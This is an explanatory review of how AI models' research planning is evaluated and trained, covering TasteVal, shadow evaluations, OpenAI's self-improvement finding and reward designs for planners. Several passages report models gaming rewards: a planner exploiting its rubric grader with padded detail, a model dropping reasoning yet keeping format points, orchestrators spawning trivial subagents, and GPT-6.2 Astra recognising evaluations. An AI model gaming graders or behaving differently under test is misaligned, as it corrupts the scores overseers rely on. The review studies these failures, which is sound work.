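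A larger problem is that the answers counted as correct are the researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

TastyBench tests research taste against citations instead of opinions. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, the paper that introduced it, ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Models compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and the resulting ranking was checked against the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 did about equally badly, and longer summaries of the methods didn't help much.

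No people took the test, so it can't show that models are worse at this than researchers. Citations are also a poor measure of an idea's value, since a paper may be cited because its authors are famous or its code is easy to use. The set includes only papers with at least 20 citations at the time of the study, so it leaves out most of the failures that a planner would want to avoid.

Weak proposals are easier to find among conference submissions. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine learning proposals from submissions to one conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that models asked to judge soundness in this way were strongly biased towards approval. If the lead used such a model to screen ten draft plans, it would probably approve some that she should reject.

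### Grading written plans

A planner also has to write plans, and one way to grade them is with a rubric, which lists what a good plan should contain and assigns points to each item. A rubric for the lead's project might give points for comparing the new filter with the current rules, fixing the tests before the first run, and testing the filter together with the training recipe. A person or a model can mark a plan this way in minutes, and some developers use rubrics to train planners too.

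Adding up rubric points can hide a serious mistake. A plan that specified every setting but left out testing the filter with the recipe would get most of the points, even though it could lead the team to choose the wrong filter. The person writing the rubric can give that test more weight, but only if they already know how important it is.

Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar problem when AI reviewers used a conference review form to judge papers written by agents. The reviewers found many of the same faults as human experts did, but listed the worst ones among many minor concerns. The agent that received the reviews gave all the concerns similar weight.

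A comparison is more informative when people and models plan the same project, because neither side gets an easier one. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues collected 32 one-page plans for eight research projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology. Human researchers and three models from mid-2025 independently wrote plans for each project. However, experts had already conceived all eight projects, so none of the plans tested whether the project was worth doing.

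Another approach is to compare plans with what researchers did next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on papers published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with 2026 publications in the same four research areas. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches or research plans. Giving the models more information about the field, or collecting more proposals, did little to close the gap.

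Under this method, a good plan scores poorly if nobody happened to pursue it. Researchers choose projects partly because of funding, fashion or the equipment they have. The results are therefore good evidence that models plan differently from people, but weaker evidence that they plan worse.

### Having people carry out the ideas

Some faults in a plan appear only when somebody carries it out. In a blind comparison, experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. Si and colleagues then had researchers carry out ideas from that comparison for *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). According to Kanke, the models' advantage disappeared.

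This shows that experts can prefer a set of ideas on paper and change their minds after seeing the results, which is a reason to distrust any test that judges only the proposal. It doesn't show that the models' ideas were worse than people's.

Carrying out 40 ideas would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, at 100 hours per idea, which is roughly the average in Wen, Si and colleagues' study of predicting research results. If 20 of the ideas came from people and 20 from models, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups only if the difference was large, about 0.9 standard deviations. The people carrying out the ideas also make their own choices, so a good engineer may get good results from a poor plan.

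### Changing the planner but not the executor

AI executors are cheaper, and a tester can use the same one for every planner. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) split research between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, designs experiments and interprets their results but can't run them. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment and writes a report.

The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and making a model resistant to adversarial prompts. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one processor and up to 120 hours of clock time. The Researcher can see its score on a validation set, but a separate test set determines the final result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to take the Researcher's role under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

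The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score ÷ model's computing time to reach the same score

A multiplier of 2 means the model needs half as much computing time as the expert. If their final scores differ, the comparison uses the lower one.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The multiplier for leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

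The models' final scores rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because progress often slows near the end of an attempt. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours and reaches 95% of their final score after the first 20. A model that finishes at 95% has a multiplier of 0.5, because the expert reached that score in half the time. If the next model matches the expert's final score, its multiplier is 1, twice as high, although its score is only about 5% better.

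Splitting the roles doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did all the work as a single agent and 0.84 when it directed the separate Coder. Both intervals are wide, so a moderate effect is still possible.

The transcripts also show a weakness in how Claude Fable 5.1 interpreted results. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it could easily have accepted a lucky result. The lead would risk the same mistake if she adopted the new filter because of a 0.4-point gain in one pair of models.

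Originality mattered less in these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the experts' submissions combined published methods, so a planner could match them by choosing and combining known methods well.

TasteVal also gives planners a clear question and a reliable score. The researchers made harder versions of four tasks by withholding the scoring method and the validation set. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts whose scores set the standard had access to the scoring method. Opus 5 often built its own tests from public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on part of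 its training data, and the results often predicted the final score poorly. A planner that isn't given a metric also has to work out how to measure progress, which ordinary benchmarks don't require.

### Letting the planner choose the experiment

Kanke gave models more freedom by letting them choose their own questions. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. Before any experiment ran, they predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked their five proposals. Two other agents then shared the work of carrying out the proposals, including those ranked last. Running the low-ranked proposals shows what would have happened under a different choice, which a normal project never reveals.

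Three models judged the results and considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. On one paper, the four larger models all listed the same check of a correctness argument first, whether working alone or in teams.

The agents were less impressive at choosing between proposals. The experiment they ranked first was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but not clearly more often than the experiment they had written down first. As far as Kanke could measure, the agents' predictions were also no more accurate than those of a new copy of the same model that had only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments.

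Because every planner used the same executors, Kanke could also find planning faults that working code would otherwise hide, such as an experiment that runs without a mistake but gives the lead nothing to use in her decision. Experiments from GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, were technically sound about as often as those from GPT-6.1 Sol. But only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's.

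The executors had at most 45 minutes on one processor for each experiment, so the study tested small first steps rather than long projects. No people proposed experiments or judged the results, so the study can compare models with one another but not with human researchers.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole projects. In their shadow evaluations, they gave an agent the main question from an unpublished study by human researchers, so it couldn't look up the answer, and asked those researchers to review the agent's paper. One question was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for.

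For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and processors for experiments. The questions did not hint at a promising approach. The agents read the literature, rented and repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

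The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the tabular-data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began when early experiments gave disappointing results.

- In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- In the tabular-data project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for couldn't exist, although it had tested only a few possibilities on limited data.

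Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again, since both had spent less than half of their model budget by the end.

These evaluations weren't designed to separate planning from execution, because the same agent did both. But the agents completed the engineering, so the rejections probably had more to do with what they chose to test and how they interpreted the results. By contrast, the same model had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the expert standard. The tasks and the standard of success were different, but one likely reason for the gap is that TasteVal gave the model a score after each experiment, while in the shadow evaluations it had to judge for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

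The team repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex. This agent found a real dataset that suited the problem, whereas the first had mostly used artificial changes to data. Its experiments were still too small, and it still made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The failure therefore wasn't specific to one model or one set of agent software.

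Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had no publishable result, which may have encouraged the weak negative paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews and most of the other material, so other researchers can check much of the interpretation.

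### OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing and controlling dangerous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding and OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests behind it in his newsletter, thezvi. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't meet the threshold, and in July none of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) did either.

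| Test | What the model has to do | Planning involved |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, using its code and logs | Interpreting a result |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output | Little |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the time needed to train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy | Choosing what to try |
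| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on a given task, within a fixed budget | Choosing what to try |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train and refine a model on competition data | Choosing what to try |

The debugging test is the closest to the lead's problem, because she also has to tell whether her unclear first result comes from a bad idea or a bug. But the test starts from an experiment that is already known to have failed. None of the five tests requires the model to choose a research question, divide a project among executors or decide whether a direction is still worth the money.

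OpenAI's finding could still be right, because a model can greatly speed up AI development by doing tasks that people have planned. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. But the finding is weak evidence that Astra could lead a project. OpenAI also reports that Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes its test results harder to interpret.

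### Whether planning lags behind

One argument that planning lags behind execution is that models do worse when testers settle less in advance. Opus 4.8 came close to the expert standard when it had a score to improve, but its papers failed when it had to decide what would count as an answer. AI companies could also delegate planning to models that did it well, yet high-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI. Kanke also cites a METR assessment of four frontier companies, which found no sign that they were letting agents choose research priorities or decide how to spend money. The companies may be cautious, although they have let agents take over a great deal of coding.

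There is also a good case that planning is improving along with models' other abilities. To finish a task that takes a person several days, an agent has to order the steps, notice when an approach has failed and try another. In Anthropic's test of next steps, newer Claude models did better than older ones at the same moments in real projects. Newer models have since overtaken those used in the shadow evaluations. On TasteVal, the multiplier of Opus 5.5 was almost three times that of Opus 4.8. Low scores at judging proposals may be weak evidence of poor judgment in models if researchers agree with each other only 53% of the time.

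The evidence for improvement is fairly strong when the question and the score are fixed, but there is very little evidence otherwise. Longer benchmark tasks alone won't fill this gap, because a model can work for a week without having to choose the question. Most long tasks are also less messy than research. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their own tasks an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for the tasks in METR's first time-horizon suite. They acknowledge that their tasks still lack some of the factors that matter most in frontier research.

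A better test would combine a shadow evaluation with a fixed executor. Testers could take 20 questions from unpublished studies and give each one to a model and to an experienced researcher from outside the original team. Both would direct the same coding agents with the same budget. Reviewers who didn't know which planner was human would choose the more useful result. If the two kinds of planner were equally good, there would be only about a 4% chance of one side or the other winning at least 15 of the 20 comparisons. At the average cost of an expert attempt in TasteVal, the human side would cost about $180,000, though longer projects would cost more. To test framing too, testers would have to give both planners only a broad goal, such as the lead's "improve the data", and let them choose the question.

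## Training models to plan research by rewarding results

Much of models' recent progress in mathematics and coding came from outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the final result of an attempt rather than its individual steps. Developers could try to teach planning the same way, but the method needs many attempts and a quick way to score them, and research projects are slow, expensive and hard to score.

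### From attempts to updates

Developers give the model a task and let it make several attempts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program scores each attempt at the end. The training algorithm then compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times, and two of the fixes pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the successful attempts an advantage of 0.75 and the failed ones an advantage of −0.25. The update makes every choice in the successful attempts a little more likely and every choice in the failed ones a little less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

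### Credit assignment in a project with twenty units

A reward for the final result doesn't identify which choices caused a success or failure. Working that out is called credit assignment. Suppose a planner divides a project into 20 units, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound, and the project succeeds only if all 20 are sound. It will succeed 36% of the time. A failed project contains 18.4 sound units on average, but the update discourages the choices behind all 20.

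This evens out over enough attempts, because good choices turn up more often in successful projects, but it can take a very long time. Suppose a vague brief lowers one unit's success rate from 95% to 75%, and so the project's from 36% to 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from final scores, developers would need about 600 attempts with each version of the brief. If they scored the unit by itself, they would need about 50 with each.

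In the web-text filter example, a low final score could mean that the research lead shouldn't have separated the filter from the training recipe, that a brief left something out, or that an agent used the old cached data. Scoring every unit helps identify bad briefs and weak executors, but not a bad division of the work, because units that depend on each other can all pass when scored separately.

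### What complete attempts cost

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 2.16 million GPU-hours. Each attempt at a task uses ten GPUs, and each update to the model needs 256 attempts, eight at each of 32 tasks.

| Length of one attempt | Complete attempts | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 216,000 | 843 |
| 3 days | 3,000 | 11 |
| 3 months | 100 | 0 |

More processors would buy more three-month attempts, but they wouldn't make each one shorter. A hundred updates, one after another, would take 25 years.

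Using the lead's project for training would take even more compute. The company has enough for 54 projects, each with her experiment budget of 40,000 GPU-hours. Scoring one of them by its effect on the large run would take 20 million GPU-hours, more than nine times the company's total.

Training on the results of much smaller experiments is also expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered training a model to propose changes to how other models are trained. Testing one proposal on a model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 GPU-hours. They estimated that a hundred training updates would need 25,600 tests and cost over $16 million. Most attempts to train planners therefore use rewards that are cheaper to obtain than the result of a full project.

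### Training an orchestrator while its workers stay frozen

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, simplified credit assignment by training only the orchestrator. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, the subagents are saved copies from an earlier stage of training, and they stay frozen, so the updates don't change them. The training treats their answers as information from outside, like search results. The reward has three parts:

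reward = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

- The performance term scores the final result.
- The parallel term rewards creating subagents. Without it, the orchestrator may do everything itself and never discover when splitting helps, which Kimi describes as a common failure.
- The finish term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. It discourages the orchestrator from creating lots of subagents without dividing the task in a meaningful way, just to collect the parallel reward.

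The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counts. Until then, an orchestrator could earn reward by splitting work into trivial subtasks, because the smallest subtasks are the easiest to finish. Moonshot also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each round. If four subagents share 40 steps equally, the round takes 11 critical steps, including one by the orchestrator. If one subagent does 37 steps and the others do one each, the round takes 38, so adding subagents that do little barely lowers the count.

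Critical steps measure time, not total work, so a hundred subagents taking ten steps each would also count as 11 critical steps. The lead has a fixed compute budget, so she would want the reward to subtract the compute that every agent uses.

With the trained orchestrator, K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% as a single agent. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, it scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7%, and it reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having more agents. But accuracy rose during training as the orchestrator used more parallel work, which suggests that the training helped.

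The published results cover searching, reading, downloading files and long-form writing, and none involve a machine learning project. Among the industrial systems in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), only K2.5's developers have publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way, and they haven't released enough detail for others to reproduce it. Freezing the workers doesn't fully solve credit assignment, because the orchestrator both divides the task and writes the briefs, and it's impossible to tell from a single final score which of the two went wrong.

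### Rewarding written plans

Developers can avoid running the project at all by rewarding the plan. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did this with rubrics drawn from published papers:

1. A language model reads a paper and writes a research goal, a reference solution and a rubric. Another model selects the best example from each paper and cuts its rubric to ten items.
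2. The model in training sees only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words.
3. A frozen copy of the original model grades the plan using the rubric and the reference solution. An item counts only if the relevant part of the plan follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort.
4. The reward is the share of items that the plan satisfies, minus a penalty if it is too long or in the wrong format.

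The grader can be the same model because checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing one without it.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals that the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. But the trained model's plans won only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study shows that the model learned to write plans experts prefer, which may not be the plans that work best.

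The model also began to exploit its grader. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more unnecessary details, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. A company training a frontier model has no stronger model to use for this check, so it would need human experts.

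Another weakness is that the question may reveal the rubric's criteria. If a research goal asks for a fully automated method and the rubric checks that the method is fully automated, a plan can earn the point by repeating the goal. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a reader could infer between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in earlier datasets from the question alone. It reduced this to 3.7% by drawing the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer that the criteria are based on from the paper's method and experiments. But this ties the reward more closely to the paper's approach, and a planner with a better idea could lose points for it.

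### Rewarding correct predictions

Published experiments already have results, so developers can reward a model for predicting those results without running new experiments. In the reinforcement learning version of their study, Mule and colleagues gave a model 3 points for choosing the better of two research ideas and took away 3 for choosing the worse one. The model could also gain or lose up to 1 point for the format of its answer, which included a space for reasoning.

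The model soon stopped reasoning but still earned the points for format. When the researchers penalised answers shorter than 600 characters, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. It produced coherent reasoning only when they first trained it on a small set of worked explanations. That version was right 71% of the time, compared with 77% for the model trained to give only the answer.

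Better predictions may depend more on records than on a stronger model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on more than 2,600 experimental records, representing over 171,000 GPU-hours. Adding research knowledge could improve the models' rankings of possible changes more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a small model trained to predict the outcomes of machine learning programs, which uses little enough compute to screen many candidates before any of them run.

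A planner also has to come up with the candidates. If developers rewarded it for correctly predicting the results of its own experiments, it could choose experiments with obvious results. The agents in Kanke's study, for example, set their own thresholds for success, and rewarding them for passing those thresholds would encourage them to set low ones.

### Training on short experiments

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models learn. The reward was GPT-6 Sol's prediction of how much each proposal would help, based on records of real experiments. At three points during training, the researchers ran some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to those records.

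Training sampled about 24,600 proposals but needed only 200 real experiments, including the initial 100. The whole process cost about $56,000. On new tasks with ordinary language models, the trained model's proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte of text. GPT-6 Sol's proposals reduced it by 0.0062, even with 300 experimental records to consult, and the untrained Qwen model's proposals increased it. The trained model also did well on a family of models left out of its training.

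The predictor needed regular checks against real results. Without updates to its records, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing. In one case, it wrongly predicted that a change to the optimizer would help, and that change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for one group of models. With updated records, the change's share fell to 8%.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to choose better experiments, and that the skill transfers to similar problems. It doesn't show that it extends to long projects, because each proposal was a single change with a fixed measure of success, and the model didn't have to divide any work or frame a question.

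A planner trained on short projects can also learn habits that don't suit large ones. In one of Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal tasks, the planner chooses text for a model with about 33.5 million parameters, which trains once on the first 500 million tokens. Tasks like this could train a planner to prefer very strict filters, because such short runs would rarely have to repeat pages, whereas the lead's large run would have to do so more often.

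The model didn't choose its own question in any of these studies. If it did, rewarding clear results would favor questions that are easy to score. Asking whether the new filter removes spam might give a clear answer 95% of the time, while asking whether the filter will help the large run might give one only 30% of the time. The spam question would then be rewarded about three times as often, even though its answer wouldn't affect the lead's decision.

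### Whether models can acquire research taste

Models used to fail at explaining jokes, reasoning about other people's beliefs and solving linguistic riddles, then became good at all three. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that research taste, the judgment that separates great researchers from competent ones, may follow the same pattern. But it also granted that taste might not come from more computing and data. In that case, progress might need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design that current models use. The company thinks progress is unlikely to stall. It also argues that most research advances through small improvements, so models could speed it up considerably without acquiring taste.

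The training results support the optimistic view for one part of taste, predicting which change will improve a score. They don't suggest that scale alone is enough, because Mule's 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 and Lin's trained model beat GPT-6 Sol. Both teams trained their models on measured results or on predictions checked against those results, and neither needed a new kind of network. Such results are scarce for long projects. Goel and colleagues, who had none, suggest that their training may have brought out planning abilities the model already had instead of teaching new ones.

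When nobody can afford to measure the result, the reward has to come from people's opinions, and experts often disagree. The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on 53% of pairs at first and 68% after discussion and filtering. Suppose every pair has a right answer, each researcher finds it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

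If researchers agree with each other 53% of the time, each is right about 62% of the time. If they agree 68% of the time, each is right about 80% of the time. At the lower rate, even a model with perfect judgment would match one researcher's first opinion only 62% of the time. Training can overcome this noise with more opinions, since a majority of nine such researchers would be right about 78% of the time. But if researchers disagree because they value different things, collecting more opinions would only teach the model the most common preference.

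The evidence on how much taste researchers share is mixed. *TIGER* (2026) describes models trained to predict the preferences of two PhD researchers. The models were right 77% and 80% of the time about the researcher they had learned from and about 75% of the time about the other, so the two researchers' preferences had a lot in common. Models trained on language models' ratings were right about these researchers only 46% to 67% of the time, which is a reason to be careful about using a language model as the judge.

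Goel's experts seem to have agreed less. All three preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals, and 31 of those plans were the trained model's. If each expert had preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, whatever the goal, we would expect about 37 unanimous results, 34 of them for the trained model. The experts therefore agreed that the trained model was better overall, but there is no sign that they agreed about particular plans. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each plan, so such disagreement would make the reward very noisy.

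It's also unclear whose taste a model should learn. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' preferred next steps with the ones human authors had proposed, without assuming that the humans were right. Some models consistently preferred other directions, and different models shared some of these preferences. Training models to copy the human authors would remove those preferences before anyone knew whether they were better.

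Developers could test whether taste learned on short projects carries over to longer ones. They would train a planner on hour-long experiments, then compare it with an untrained copy on new projects lasting an hour, three days and several weeks. Both planners would use the same executors. Testing needs far fewer attempts than training. Giving each planner 20 three-day projects would take 28,800 GPU-hours, about 1.3% of the invented training budget. If the trained planner's advantage shrank as the projects got longer, short experiments wouldn't be enough to teach it the lead's job.
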